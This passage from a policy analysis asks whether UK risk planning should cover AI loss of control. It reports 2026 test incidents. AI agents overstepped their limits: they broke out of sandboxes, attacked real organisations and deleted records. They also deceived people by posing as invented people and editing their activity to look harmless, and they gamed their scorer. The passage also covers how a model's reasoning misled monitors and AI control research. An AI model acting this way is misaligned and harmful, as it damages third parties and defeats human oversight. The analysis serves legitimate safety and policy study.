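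- An internal research model broke into one company's application, worked out that it was real and stopped.

In July, Anthropic considered these incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. It later withdrew that interpretation. In a fuller assessment, Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from several points in the incident with stronger hints that the internet was real. The model stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and that it was reckless about the consequences. The research model may have stopped by luck, since it continued the attack in most reruns.

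Anthropic also found a fourth incident, from January 2026, which its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. In all four cases, a single agent was pursuing its assigned task, and the company found no attempt to evade oversight.

### AISI's own incident

AISI discovered its incident on 28 July, while running a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

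In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It posed as several invented people to press the project's volunteer maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. When someone challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Another agent left messages inviting agents in other runs to collaborate, and some of those agents later found and used the accounts it had left.

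AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they did not break out of their sandbox. It had also turned off the developers' safeguards against hacking and had not told the agents what they must not do online. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led agents to believe that the exercise had no legitimate solution. But AISI noted that the mistake does not fully explain their behaviour, because agents also overstepped in runs where they had everything they needed.

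| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Blocked, but agents broke out | Left open by mistake | Allowed on purpose |
| Scale | About 700 agents in the attack | Seven runs in four incidents | 10 of 122 runs |
| Coordination between agents | Extensive | None | Some |
| Known damage | Agents took credentials and limited private data | Agents took data and credentials and deleted records | None found |
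| Who noticed | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Anthropic, in a later review | AISI's security staff |

### What the minister told Parliament

On 7 September, Narayan told Parliament that, across the incidents, agents had got round technical controls, reached real systems, set up their own communication channels and tried to get people to do things that the agents' operators had not intended. He did not use the phrase "loss of control". He warned that if AI capabilities advance faster than the techniques for securing and directing AI systems, this "could pose a significant risk to public safety and national security".

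He also cautioned that all the incidents happened in testing or development, in some cases with safeguards deliberately reduced, and that some environments were misconfigured and some tasks were impossible. He added that existing security measures, together with comprehensive monitoring, would "almost certainly" have prevented the incidents.

Most of these caveats are well supported. OpenAI found that its models were more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software of its public ChatGPT product. It also found that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in if it had been running.

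Narayan said that some models had continued to believe they were in a simulation after reaching the real internet. This caveat is weaker than it looks. A week earlier, Anthropic had suggested in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its models might have interpreted the evidence to suit that belief. The same belief also affected monitoring. When Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the event, they missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Anthropic's separate system for blocking dangerous actions as they happen did catch the behaviour.

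The claim about prevention is probably right, but it is less reassuring than it sounds because three organisations with unusual expertise in AI risk knew about most of these precautions and had not applied them. Narayan also pointed out that the organisations the agents attacked had met their own countries' cyber security standards.

### Capability and intent

OpenAI's agents broke into a real company with working defences, which partly answers the question AISI left open in May. The incidents also show that agents can coordinate on a large scale without anyone asking them to. The Anthropic cases required less skill, since those models mostly exploited basic weaknesses such as poor passwords.

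They are weaker evidence that agents can resist people who are trying to stop them. AISI ended all the runs within an hour of its first alert, and OpenAI began shutting down the tests once it understood the problem. Under Bengio and colleagues' definition, none of these was a loss of control, because regaining control was neither impossible nor extremely costly. In 2025 the head of MI5 spoke of autonomous AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control", which describes the OpenAI case well.

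The evidence suggests that the agents were trying to complete their tasks, with too little regard for how they did it. AISI had never told its agents to deceive anyone, and considered the deception a by-product of pursuing the task. Greenblatt reported that OpenAI's agents put a great deal of work into fooling the scorer but only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. The agents' beliefs are harder to establish. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes reasoning in which one of AISI's agents thought the website was probably "genuinely real", yet the agent apparently treated the developers there as part of the exercise.

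Flawed training may be one cause. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 sets of tasks where cheating could earn a high score. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other organisations' systems to succeed at its tasks. The model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models did not behave as badly.

### From a failed test to a national emergency

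A sceptic can accept all of this and still see little reason for alarm. The developers told AI agents to hack, removed the filters that normally stop them, gave some of them impossible problems and let them run unattended for hours or days. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried* concluded that models "don't necessarily go rogue on their own". Anthropic thinks its models are unlikely to behave this way in ordinary use, and AISI found no clear sign of similar activity outside tests. On this view, the incidents are a reason to fix test environments, and officials who plan for emergencies such as floods can ignore them.

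Out-Law reported that some commentators asked whether the incidents were a publicity stunt. This is hard to believe of the OpenAI case, because another company discovered it first, or of AISI, because it has no AI model to sell.

Those who find the incidents alarming can point first to how little staff noticed. OpenAI's agents were using unauthorised message boards for about two months before the company understood the danger, and the organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not detected the attacks on them. Businesses that use AI agents will often have less expertise than these developers. Other people will also soon have similar models. Anyone can download and run open-weight models, and developers cannot switch off copies they do not host. AISI found that the best open-weight models trail the leading models' cyber abilities by only four to seven months.

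Test results for newer models are mixed. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer Claude models did so about 30% of the time. But AISI found in September that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's previous models.

Anthropic's first search found six relevant runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. In AISI's exercise, Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. AISI gave every agent open internet access and a difficult task, while Anthropic searched a much wider range of tests, so neither figure can be used to estimate how often agents would overstep in a hospital or a bank. To estimate the chance of an emergency within five years, officials would also need to know how many agents will be in use, what systems they will be able to reach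 and how closely people will watch them.

The sceptics are right that the incidents provide little evidence of how agents behave with normal safeguards. But a risk assessment also has to consider what happens when people leave the safeguards off, as all three organisations had done. An incident that does limited damage to a few organisations is therefore no longer speculative. An emergency on the scale of the UK's worst risks would require much more, such as agents keeping control of essential services while people try to remove them.

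The summer's incidents provide part of the "engineer's description" of a catastrophe that McLean said was missing in 2023. They show in detail some early steps: agents leaving a test environment, coordinating and breaking into another organisation. The later steps remain largely untested. Staying on other people's computers was among the tasks models did worst in AISI's self-replication tests, but those results date from summer 2025, before any of the models in these incidents existed.

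## Loss of control in security and cyber documents

Loss of control has no entry of its own in the UK's National Risk Register (NRR), but UK security officials have treated it as part of their work since 2025. The head of MI5, the domestic security service, raised the danger in two annual speeches, and in October 2026 the government announced that it might use a cyber security law against it. Security agencies can start work on a danger without scoring its likelihood or agreeing on a worst case, so it was easier for them to take up loss of control than for the government to add it to the register. But these agencies mostly deal with attackers, and some kinds of loss of control involve nothing that looks like an attack.

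### The AI Security Institute's new name

In February 2025, the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). It said the change was to "reflect its focus on serious AI risks with security implications", as quoted by the House of Lords Library.

Loss of control stayed in the remit of the AI Security Institute (AISI). In November 2025, Baroness Lloyd, a government minister in the Lords, gave Parliament three examples of the risks AISI works on: AI that helps people develop chemical and biological weapons, AI that helps them commit fraud or other crimes, and autonomous systems that might escape control. Unlike the first two, loss of control doesn't require a person to use AI to do harm.

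Two AISI teams work on loss of control. The control team designs ways to stop an AI system from undermining the people in charge of it. In one design, a second AI system monitors the first and flags suspicious behaviour for a person to check. The alignment team funds research into training methods that reward the behaviour people want. The control team's work is close to ordinary security, since a bank also monitors trusted employees in case one steals. Alignment has no close equivalent in policing or cyber defence, because alignment researchers aim to build a system that would behave well even if nobody were watching.

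Lloyd was asked whether the government had carried out a risk assessment on superintelligent AI and national security, but she did not say. She wrote that there was "considerable debate and uncertainty" about artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence, but that "the possibility of their development must be taken seriously". That remark is about whether such systems might be built, not whether they would escape control. Lloyd added that AISI's role was to build an evidence base, which suggests that the government did not yet have a finished assessment, though her answer is also consistent with a classified one.

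### MI5's speeches of 2025 and 2026

In his annual threat update on 16 October 2025, MI5 director general Sir Ken McCallum discussed autonomous systems that might evade human oversight and control, which he called "the next frontier". The remarks came near the end of a passage on AI. He told his audience to expect MI5, the signals intelligence agency GCHQ and AISI to be thinking already about what defending the country might require in the years ahead. He did not estimate how likely the danger was.

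McCallum also said that AI "may never 'mean' us harm", but that ignoring its potential to cause harm would be reckless. He was arguing that an AI system with no hostile intent could still be a matter for MI5. This was a change from the government's intelligence-based paper of 2023, which counted dangers as threats only if a deliberate actor was behind them.

Lord Fairfax, a Conservative peer, quoted McCallum's warning in a question for a Lords debate in January 2026 on how the government was keeping advanced AI "safe and controllable".

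McCallum raised the idea again, in different words, in his next update, on 13 October 2026. Most of his remarks on AI concerned misuse. According to Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026), he described attackers using AI to improve their reconnaissance, propaganda tailored to individuals, AI-enabled drones and, as his greatest worry about misuse, terrorists developing biological weapons. He then presented AI as a risk in itself, saying that people had no experience of facing "an actor which is smarter than we are". *MI5 opens an AI threat centre* (Constantin, 2026) quotes this remark alongside his warning that AI could out-think us.

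The 2026 wording is more alarming but less precise about control. In 2025 McCallum described a system that might evade the people overseeing it. In 2026 he described how intelligent a system might be, but a very intelligent system could still obey its operators. The word "actor" matters more, because MI5 normally uses it for spies, terrorists and hostile states, and McCallum was now applying it to the technology.

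In the same speech, McCallum announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre inside MI5, the service's third such centre after those for terrorism and state threats. It includes experts from AISI, the National Crime Agency and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that helps organisations defend their networks. He said its job was to "separate the bluster from the realities" and give the government "a single version of the truth".

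A centre like this could help with the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), the classified assessment behind the register, by giving departments a shared description of loss of control to score. However, it is unclear how the centre will divide its time between AI systems acting on their own and terrorists and states using AI.

Outside readers of the speech could easily miss the part about AI itself. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Unpacking MI5’s Warning on a ‘New Era’ of Security Threats*, Farah Pandith, an expert on extremism, praised McCallum for recognising the threat of AI "in the hands of bad actors" and supported the new centre. She also listed what she thought he had left out, such as the role of algorithms in radicalising young people. Neither her praise nor her list of omissions included AI as a danger in its own right. That is natural for a specialist in extremism,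 but many people in national security have similar specialisms.

Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, the foreign intelligence service, warned in Doha on 5 December 2026 of "potentially catastrophic risks" from AI and a coming period of cyber disruption, according to CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement*. She also warned that AI could advance beyond humanity's ability to control it, according to *MI6 Chief Warns Humanity Could Lose Control of Artificial Intelligence*, a newsletter article by The Intellectualist (2026) that draws on Sky News reporting. She called for safeguards including crisis hotlines with China.

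### The US threat assessment

The US intelligence community's 2026 threat assessment is the obvious American document to compare with these speeches. We have not verified whether it describes AI systems escaping human control, so it is not evidence that US intelligence officials share or reject MI5's concern.

A call for humans to keep control of weapons would not be enough to count as a warning about loss of control, because it concerns which decisions a military should hand over to machines. A commander who deliberately lets a drone choose its own targets may be making a terrible decision, but the drone has not escaped human control. McCallum's 2025 warning was about a system that people had meant to keep under control.

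American officials have written about misuse of AI. The Council on Foreign Relations cites a Department of Homeland Security document that highlighted an AI-generated newsreader created by supporters of the Islamic State. An assessment could include many such examples without mentioning loss of control.

### RAND Europe's plan for an incident

The most practical of the 2025 documents is *Strengthening emergency preparedness and response for AI loss of control incidents*, which RAND published in July. The UK government commissioned the research organisation RAND Europe to study how to respond if an AI system escaped control. The House of Lords Library groups the report's main recommendations under detection, escalation, and containment and mitigation.

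For detection, RAND wanted governments, developers and others to agree on what loss of control is and on the signs that it is happening. For escalation, it recommended that developers have clear procedures for raising the alarm, and that governments consider requiring developers to report incidents. It also wanted protected channels for employees who speak out. For containment, it recommended that developers prepare measures they could use quickly and adapt to the situation.

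Suppose an AI agent at a developer starts renting servers and copying itself onto them. A night-shift engineer has to recognise the unexpected cloud bills as a warning sign rather than an accounting error, and know whom to wake up. That person has to know whom to call in government. Someone then has to get several cloud companies to suspend the right accounts before the agent opens new ones. If any of these people has to work out the procedure during the incident, the agent has more time to spread. OpenAI's staff had trouble recognising a warning sign in 2026, when they saw their agents' unauthorised message board weeks before they understood what it was for.

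RAND gave developers much of the work because they are likely to notice a problem first and know the most about the system. This works less well once copies of the system are running on computers the developer does not control. The Centre for AI Safety, a US non-profit, has proposed making cloud companies legally liable for escaped AI systems on their hardware, which would give them a reason to look for such systems. It also wants countries to agree on "off switches" for systems that have evaded control. Both proposals address this gap, but an international off switch would be far harder to arrange than an emergency phone list.

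The government has acted on only part of RAND's advice. When an MP asked for a definition in early 2026, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, did not give one. The government began considering incident and near-miss reporting in October 2026, after several real incidents. The main measures it announced that month did not include whistleblower protection.

### Money for agents, and much more for cyber defence

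In September 2026, Narayan announced £115 million for AI biosecurity and for responding to incidents involving AI agents. The money comes from the Defence Investment Plan, which shows how far loss of control had moved into the security field. Narayan did not say how much each programme would get.

| Funding | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Defence Investment Plan | £115 million | AI biosecurity, and response to AI agent incidents |
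| Government Cyber Action Plan | £210 million | Cyber security of public services |
| Wider economy | £90 million over three years | Cyber resilience of businesses and others |
| Budget of 2026 | £500 million | Testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defence, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils |

The response capability is the only item in the table that is specifically for incidents caused by AI agents. The other programmes may help too, because an agent that breaks into a hospital's network has to get past the same defences as a criminal. But the total is a poor measure of how seriously the government takes loss of control, since the government would need most of this money for cyber defence anyway.

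The NCSC and AISI are jointly working out how the government should respond to agent incidents. The NCSC knows how to deal with a compromised network, while AISI knows how AI models behave and how to test them. In August 2026 the NCSC published advice on deploying AI agents securely. After AISI's own agents took unauthorised actions online, the institute drew on NCSC advice to restrict internet access and monitor tests as they happen.

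### Loss of control in a cyber security bill

On 12 October 2026, the day before McCallum's speech, the Cabinet Office announced that the government would explore strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, and the wider rules around it, against emerging AI risks, including loss of control. The bill was already going through Parliament. Officials said they would work out the details with parliamentarians, technical experts and the organisations that would have to follow the rules, so the government had promised to consider the risk but had not created a duty.

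The UK had no AI law to amend. The Labour Party had promised in 2024 to introduce binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models, but by the end of 2025 it had not published a bill. That December, Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, told MPs she was considering action in specific areas, not "a big all-encompassing bill". It was quicker to add new requirements to a cyber security bill that was already in the Lords.

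The bill tightens security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and extends them to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Organisations will have to report serious attacks within 24 hours, and those that skimp on security will face larger fines. Narayan had said in September that the government might also put protections for autonomous systems into a code of practice, NCSC guidance or the Cyber Assessment Framework, which organisations use to check their cyber security. Officials can usually revise guidance faster than Parliament can change a law, which is useful when the technology changes every few months.

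These duties fall mainly on organisations that an AI agent might damage. If a developer's agent broke into a water company during a test, the water company would have to report the attack if it was serious and the company noticed it. The developer is more likely to know that an AI agent was responsible, what its instructions were and whether other copies are still running. Unless the rules also cover the developer, the government may hear about the break-in without learning the most useful facts.

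Reporting near misses would help here, because a near miss may have no victim to report it. Companies do not always disclose incidents promptly or know about all of them. Constantin reported that, on the day of McCallum's speech, OpenAI told MPs that more incidents of AI agents going rogue might come to light. The same week, Narayan warned that a major cyber attack like a recent one on Australian healthcare was "likely, if not inevitable" in the UK. Woollacott (2026), in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, linked this comparison to news that OpenAI's agents had breached Australia's Medicare systems, and that the country's prime minister thought OpenAI had taken far too long to reveal it.

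Narayan's comparison shows that it may matter little to a hospital whether an attack or a loss of control exposed its records. The distinction matters more for prevention. Governments can try to deter or arrest criminals, but to prevent a loss of control they have to make the developer change how it trains, tests and monitors its agents.

### The prime minister's principle

On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that humans "must always retain control over AI systems" and announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. He was particularly worried about AI systems that improve themselves without human direction. He asked AISI to publish a letter from its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, about the growing risks. It appeared as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

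AISI told Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). This assessment concerns safeguards and does not include a probability that a system will escape. Still, it gives officials less reason for reassurance, because they can no longer assume that today's methods will keep working.

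Burnham also proposed four principles for an international agreement in 2027. The first is that AI should do what people want, and that people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. This is broader than the Cabinet Office's description of AI systems that "evade human oversight". A ministry that no longer understood its AI benefits system would fail to meet this principle, even if the system had never hidden anything.

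His more immediate measures were about cyber security. A few days earlier, someone had attacked the Department for Work and Pensions, apparently with the help of AI tools. Burnham ordered an investigation and a review of every department's cyber defences. He also promised an amendment to the cyber bill committing the government to review whether its own services should come under the new rules. The attack appears to have been misuse of AI rather than loss of control, but the same announcement covered both the attack and the principle about human control.

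### What changes when AI is treated as an intruder

Security staff have a standard response to a network intruder. They identify the computers the intruder has reached, disconnect them, cancel stolen passwords, remove the intruder's software and restore the systems from backups. They can start before they know who is responsible. Much of this would also work against an AI agent that had broken in from outside.

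An AI agent that the organisation itself installed poses a problem more like that of a dishonest employee than that of an outside intruder. It already has passwords and permission to use the system, and most of what it does is legitimate. Staff have to realise that it has gone wrong before they can remove it, and they may depend on it to keep the service running. AISI's control research is useful here because it assumes that a system inside the organisation might be untrustworthy.

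The comparison with an employee can also mislead. An investigator who looks for a hostile motive may not find one, because the agents in the summer's incidents were apparently trying to complete their tasks. The causes included badly designed tests, weak isolation and probably training that rewarded cheating. Treating the AI as an enemy could lead officials to spend heavily on defences and too little on fixing those causes.

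Involving the security agencies also brings people and money. MI5 has a centre to assess threats from AI, the NCSC and AISI are planning how to respond to incidents, and there is a defence budget for a new capability. A lead department in the NSRA would need all of these. It is less clear which organisation would be in charge during an emergency, especially if an AI agent had disrupted hospitals, power and banking at once.

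However, more of the work becomes secret. McCallum promised the government a single version of the truth, but MI5 does not normally publish its detailed assessments. If its new centre estimates the chance of a loss-of-control incident, outsiders may never see the estimate or be able to challenge it. There are good reasons to keep some information secret, such as a weakness that an agent used to break in, but a hospital still needs to know what kind of failure to prepare for. The government has shown that it can be more open. AISI published a detailed account of its own incident, and Burnham had the AISI directors' letter published.

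Slow loss of oversight gets less attention. Suppose a council uses AI to decide which children social workers should visit, and over five years lets its experienced staff go until nobody can tell whether the system's decisions are sensible. The council has then lost control in the passive sense, but there is no break-in to detect and no incident to report within 24 hours, and MI5 would have little reason to investigate. The council may find out only after a child has been harmed.

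UK guidance for regulators from February 2024 says that people must be able to intervene in an AI system and potentially interrupt it, however safe or autonomous it is. This is not a legal requirement, and a council could keep the ability to switch a system off but no longer employ anyone who knows when to do so.

### Arguments about the security framing

Supporters of treating loss of control as a security matter can point out that this approach leads to government action. Between September and November 2026, the government announced funding, a threat centre, a review of the law and work on incident response. The register had led to nothing comparable for this risk. Many of the precautions would also be worthwhile even if no AI system ever escaped, because better passwords, isolated networks and tested backups protect against criminals too.

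Security officials could also adapt the NSRA's method for assessing attacks, which can be used for dangers with few precedents. The method combines intent, capability and vulnerability, and officials could replace intent with a model's tendency to exceed its instructions. AISI can test models for this tendency and for hacking ability, and the NCSC can judge how well hospitals or power companies would resist an attack. The result would be uncertain because models may behave differently in tests, but it would be more useful to a department than a general warning about superintelligence.

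Critics can answer that misuse will usually get more attention than loss of control. Terrorists, hostile states and criminals are already attacking the UK, while a serious loss of control has not happened. A threat centre that has to choose between a known terrorist cell and a possible future AI system will reasonably deal with the terrorists first. The budgets and the reception of McCallum's 2026 speech support this.

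Security work also tends to be national, but AI systems move across borders. Narayan acknowledged that no country could deal with these risks alone. If an escaped system spread from American servers to Chinese ones, officials in both countries would need to exchange technical details quickly, which their intelligence agencies would normally be reluctant to do. Metreweli's proposal for hotlines with China shows that a security official can see this problem too. Hotlines would help only if officials admitted that one of their own country's systems had escaped.

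The security framing is most justified for sudden incidents, such as an agent that breaks into a cloud provider and has to be removed within hours. For these, the UK can use skills and institutions it already has. Relying on the same agencies would be a mistake for a council that can no longer check its own decisions, because it needs regulators, auditors and trained staff long before MI5 or the NCSC has anything to respond to.

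## The argument that the evidence is too thin for a register

An official who wants to keep loss of control out of the National Risk Register (NRR) can argue that nobody knows enough to assess it. An entry needs a believable scenario and a percentage likelihood, and both are hard to produce for an AI system that escapes human control. This argument is good against an entry on human extinction but weaker against one on a contained emergency, such as AI agents disabling dozens of hospitals for several weeks, because the register already includes hazards that are very unlikely or very hard to score.

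When Dan Jarvis answered the MP's question about the register in February 2026, he did not cite weak evidence as a reason for omitting loss of control. The version of the argument below therefore combines the government's published rules with doubts that officials and their advisers have expressed elsewhere.

1. An entry needs a plausible, specific scenario. This is official policy. The UK government wrote in its 2026 guide that all the risks in the register are "realistic possible manifestations" with a national impact.
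2. An entry needs a defensible likelihood. This is close to official policy. According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, the department that owns a non-malicious risk works out a percentage from "extensive data, modelling, and expert analysis".
3. Loss of control has no past cases, and experts disagree about it. The science and technology department, DSIT, reported the disagreement in 2023. The point about past cases is a reconstruction.
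4. Present AI systems could not cause it within the period that the register covers. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned but did not write, supports the claim about present systems. The claim about the period is a reconstruction.
5. Loss of control should therefore stay out of the register. This conclusion is also a reconstruction.

### Whether officials can write a specific scenario

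Dame Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, said in 2023 that nobody had an engineer's description of how AI would cause a catastrophe. There is still no such description for extinction. Anyone writing a register entry on it would have to explain how an AI system gained control of critical systems around the world and defeated every attempt to stop it. The register's drafting rules also exclude highly unlikely extremes.

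A contained emergency requires far fewer steps. Officials can also describe the damage in detail without knowing exactly what will cause it. The register's pandemic scenario is about "disease X", a pathogen that nobody has identified yet. The scenario assumes that 50% of people fall ill, and the UK government acknowledges that the actual figure could be higher or lower.

A sceptic can reply that past pandemics show how an unknown pathogen might spread, but no past event shows how an AI agent that resists removal might behave. This is a fair point about the agent's behaviour, but planners know more about the damage. The UK government's 2025 register illustrates its entry on cyber attacks against health care with an incident from 2024. Hospitals that lose their IT face many of the same problems whether a criminal or an AI agent is responsible.

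Because of that similarity, a sceptic can also argue that existing plans may already cover the damage. In 2021 the Cabinet Office commissioned the Royal Academy of Engineering to review the method behind the 2019 National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA). The academy's report, *Building resilience*, supported planning for common consequences but said assessors should also look for consequences specific to each risk. For loss of control over AI, one such consequence would be software that reinstalls itself while staff try to restore a hospital's records.

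The Royal Academy of Engineering also recommended that officials develop several scenarios for each risk instead of a single worst case, because versions of the same risk can differ greatly in likelihood and impact. The register already has separate entries for coastal, river and surface water flooding. DSIT could likewise write a scenario about a contained loss of control and leave extinction to foresight papers, which do not have to assign a probability.

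### Whether the likelihood has to be reliable

The engineers consulted more than 130 people from government departments, local resilience forums and other public bodies. They concluded that likelihood is "especially challenging to quantify" for events that have never occurred and for malicious threats. The government scores terrorist attacks anyway, so uncertainty about likelihood does not by itself keep a risk off the register.

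The Royal Academy of Engineering went further and recommended that likelihood should not be the main basis for prioritising risks. It proposed a different matrix, which compares the impact of a risk with how well prepared the country is for it. A high-impact disaster that the country is poorly prepared for would get attention first, even if nobody can say how likely it is. The Academy tried the matrix out on a flooding scenario with staff from Defra and the Environment Agency.

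Loss of control would probably rank high on that matrix, but the proposal covers any risk with a "non-zero likelihood", which includes almost any disaster that someone can imagine. Officials would still need a way to exclude risks such as an alien invasion. The engineers also accepted that likelihood matters when a country cannot expand its response quickly. That seems to be the case for AI, since it could take years to build the ability to disconnect a large cloud provider without shutting down hospitals.

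A rough estimate may be good enough, because governments already use some very rough likelihoods. In a summary of their paper in the journal *Risk Analysis*, Boyd and Wilson (2023) gave examples from a report by Kevin Kohler. Switzerland's national risk assessment put the chance of a severe solar storm at 1 in 80 per year in 2015, but by 2020 it put the chance of a storm of the same strength at 1 in 1,700. Over five years, the period the UK's scale uses, the first figure gives about 6%, which scores 4, and the second gives about 0.3%, which scores 2.

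Their volcano example is less convincing. The Swiss put the chance of an eruption affecting Switzerland at 1 in 70,000, while the UK's figure was between 1 in 20 and 1 in 4. But the two countries are different distances from Iceland, and the two assessments may cover different eruptions.

Defenders of the omission can point out that solar storms leave physical traces. Researchers have found signs of ancient storms in tree rings, which may show that large storms are more common than the Swiss thought. There is no such record for AI agents, so a department would have to rely more heavily on expert judgement, and how it collected that judgement would matter a lot.

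Beard and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, called for more use of structured methods in making such estimates. In a Delphi study, for instance, experts give their estimates separately, see a summary of the others' answers, and can then revise their own. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used this method with 272 experts from around the world, so a government could organise a similar study. This would give it a more careful estimate, though the experts could still all be wrong.

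In *Written evidence (RSK0092)*, Hilton told a House of Lords inquiry that the NSRA did not sufficiently explore risks whose likelihood is hard to estimate. The evidence drew on interviews with twelve civil servants and an analysis of how well the UK had prepared for Covid-19.

### Scoring loss of control on the UK scales

To score a scenario, officials need the chance that it happens at least once during the assessment period, which is five years for accidents and two years for malicious risks. If a department estimates the yearly chance as p, and p stays the same, the chance over n years is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The yearly figures below are illustrations, not estimates of the real danger.

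| Chance per year | Over five years | Score if non-malicious | Over two years | Score if malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | 0.15% | 1 | 0.06% | 1 |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2 | just under 0.2% | 1 |
| 0.3% | 1.5% | 3 | 0.6% | 2 |
| 1% | 4.9% | 3 | 2.0% | 3 |
| 2% | 9.6% | 4 | 4.0% | 3 |

In three of the five rows, calling the AI system "malicious" lowers the score by one, even though the word makes the danger sound worse. The UK government describes malicious threats as coming from "malign actors who seek to do us harm". An AI agent that causes damage while trying to complete its task does not fit that description well, so five years is the natural choice unless someone deliberately built the agent to cause harm.

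The periods have also changed. In the 2019 assessment, according to the Royal Academy of Engineering, departments estimated the chance of each scenario in the next year alone, using the same percentage bands as today. An accident with a yearly chance of 0.1% would have scored 1 under that method but now scores 2.

The table uses a constant yearly chance, which suits earthquakes better than AI. If the yearly chance started at 0.1% and doubled every year as AI agents became more capable and more common, the total over five years would be about 3%, which scores 3. The yearly chance could also fall if safeguards improved faster than capabilities.

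A department could calculate the yearly probability from smaller estimates. Suppose AI agents make one serious attempt a year to stop people removing them from an important network. Suppose also that one attempt in ten gets past the first safeguards, one in ten of those spreads to enough organisations to cause a national emergency, and one in ten of those emergencies lasts more than a week. The result is 1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1% a year.

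Each of the three fractions could be wrong by a factor of three, which is not an unusually large error for a new technology. If all three are too low, the chance over five years is about 13%, which scores 4. If all three are too high, it is about 0.02%, which scores 1. An entry that spans four of the five likelihood scores would hardly help officials rank AI against floods. This is a better reason to leave loss of control out than the general complaint that it has never happened.

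Officials mark the uncertainty around each score in the register, so a risk's entry can at least show a wide range. Breaking the estimate into parts also helps officials see what to investigate. They could run an exercise to test how long several cloud companies would take to remove an agent from their networks, and replace one of the guesses with a better estimate.

Impact is easier to score, but every scenario with more than 1,000 deaths gets a 5. A 0.5% chance of 2,000 deaths and a 0.5% chance of everyone in the UK dying would therefore appear in the same cell of the matrix. With a UK population of about 69 million, the expected number of deaths is 10 in the first case and about 345,000 in the second. If officials continued the scale upwards, with five times as many deaths at each level, the death of the whole population would score about 11.

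Boyd and Wilson criticised risk matrices for the same reason. They invented six risks and plotted them by likelihood and impact. Three ended up close together near the top right corner, where the most serious risks go, although one had 20 times the expected deaths of another. They also varied the time horizon, the type of scenario, the value given to future harm and the rule for making decisions. The order of the six risks changed in seven of eight analyses.

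The impact scale stops at 5, so including extinction in a scenario can only lower its overall score, because it makes the scenario less likely and cannot raise the impact. A department that wants ministers to take loss of control seriously would therefore do better to describe a smaller disaster.

### No past cases, and divided experts

No country has had a national emergency caused by an AI system that people could not stop. But by the end of summer 2026 there had been several near misses, in which AI agents attacked real organisations during tests. The Royal Academy of Engineering wanted any near miss, in the UK or abroad, to trigger a review of the relevant risk assessments. The 2026 register came out on 14 July, a week before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into another company, so officials could not have taken the break-in into account. The next edition will show more clearly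 how they assess such evidence.

Near misses alone are not enough to estimate how often the full disaster will occur. An engineer can compare near misses at chemical plants with decades of explosions to estimate how many near misses occur for each explosion, but nobody can do this for AI agents yet.

Disagreement among experts creates a different problem. Suppose half of a panel thinks the yearly chance is 0.01% and the other half thinks it is 1%. Over five years, those chances become 0.05% and 4.9%. Their average is about 2.5%, mostly because of the higher figure, and it scores 3, which is higher than many of the hazards already listed. If officials instead use 0.1% a year, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, the score is 2. Officials could defend either method, but neither justifies leaving the scenario out because the experts disagree.

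Sceptics can object that the experts have no track record, since nobody has correctly predicted a loss-of-control emergency. Officials could at least ask these experts for predictions that can be checked soon, such as whether another AI agent will break out of a test environment in the next six months. Officials should give less weight to experts who do badly, although a good score on these questions doesn't guarantee a correct forecast of a national emergency.

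Some of the disagreement may also come from the question experts are asked. An expert who thinks extinction is absurd might find a three-week hospital outage believable. A panel needs a written scenario so that its members are all assessing the same event, and officials who wait for experts to agree before writing one may wait a long time.

### What AI could do within five years

The 2026 International AI Safety Report's finding is a good reason to doubt that the systems of early 2026 could have caused a catastrophe. But the report used a strict definition of loss of control, and it predates the models involved in the summer's incidents.

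An accident entry published now would run until late 2031, so it would also have to cover the systems that companies release in the meantime. At the rate the AI Security Institute (AISI) has estimated, the length of the hacking tasks that AI models can complete would double about a dozen times in five years. It would be unwise for any department to assume either that the trend will last that long or that the systems of 2031 will have today's limits.

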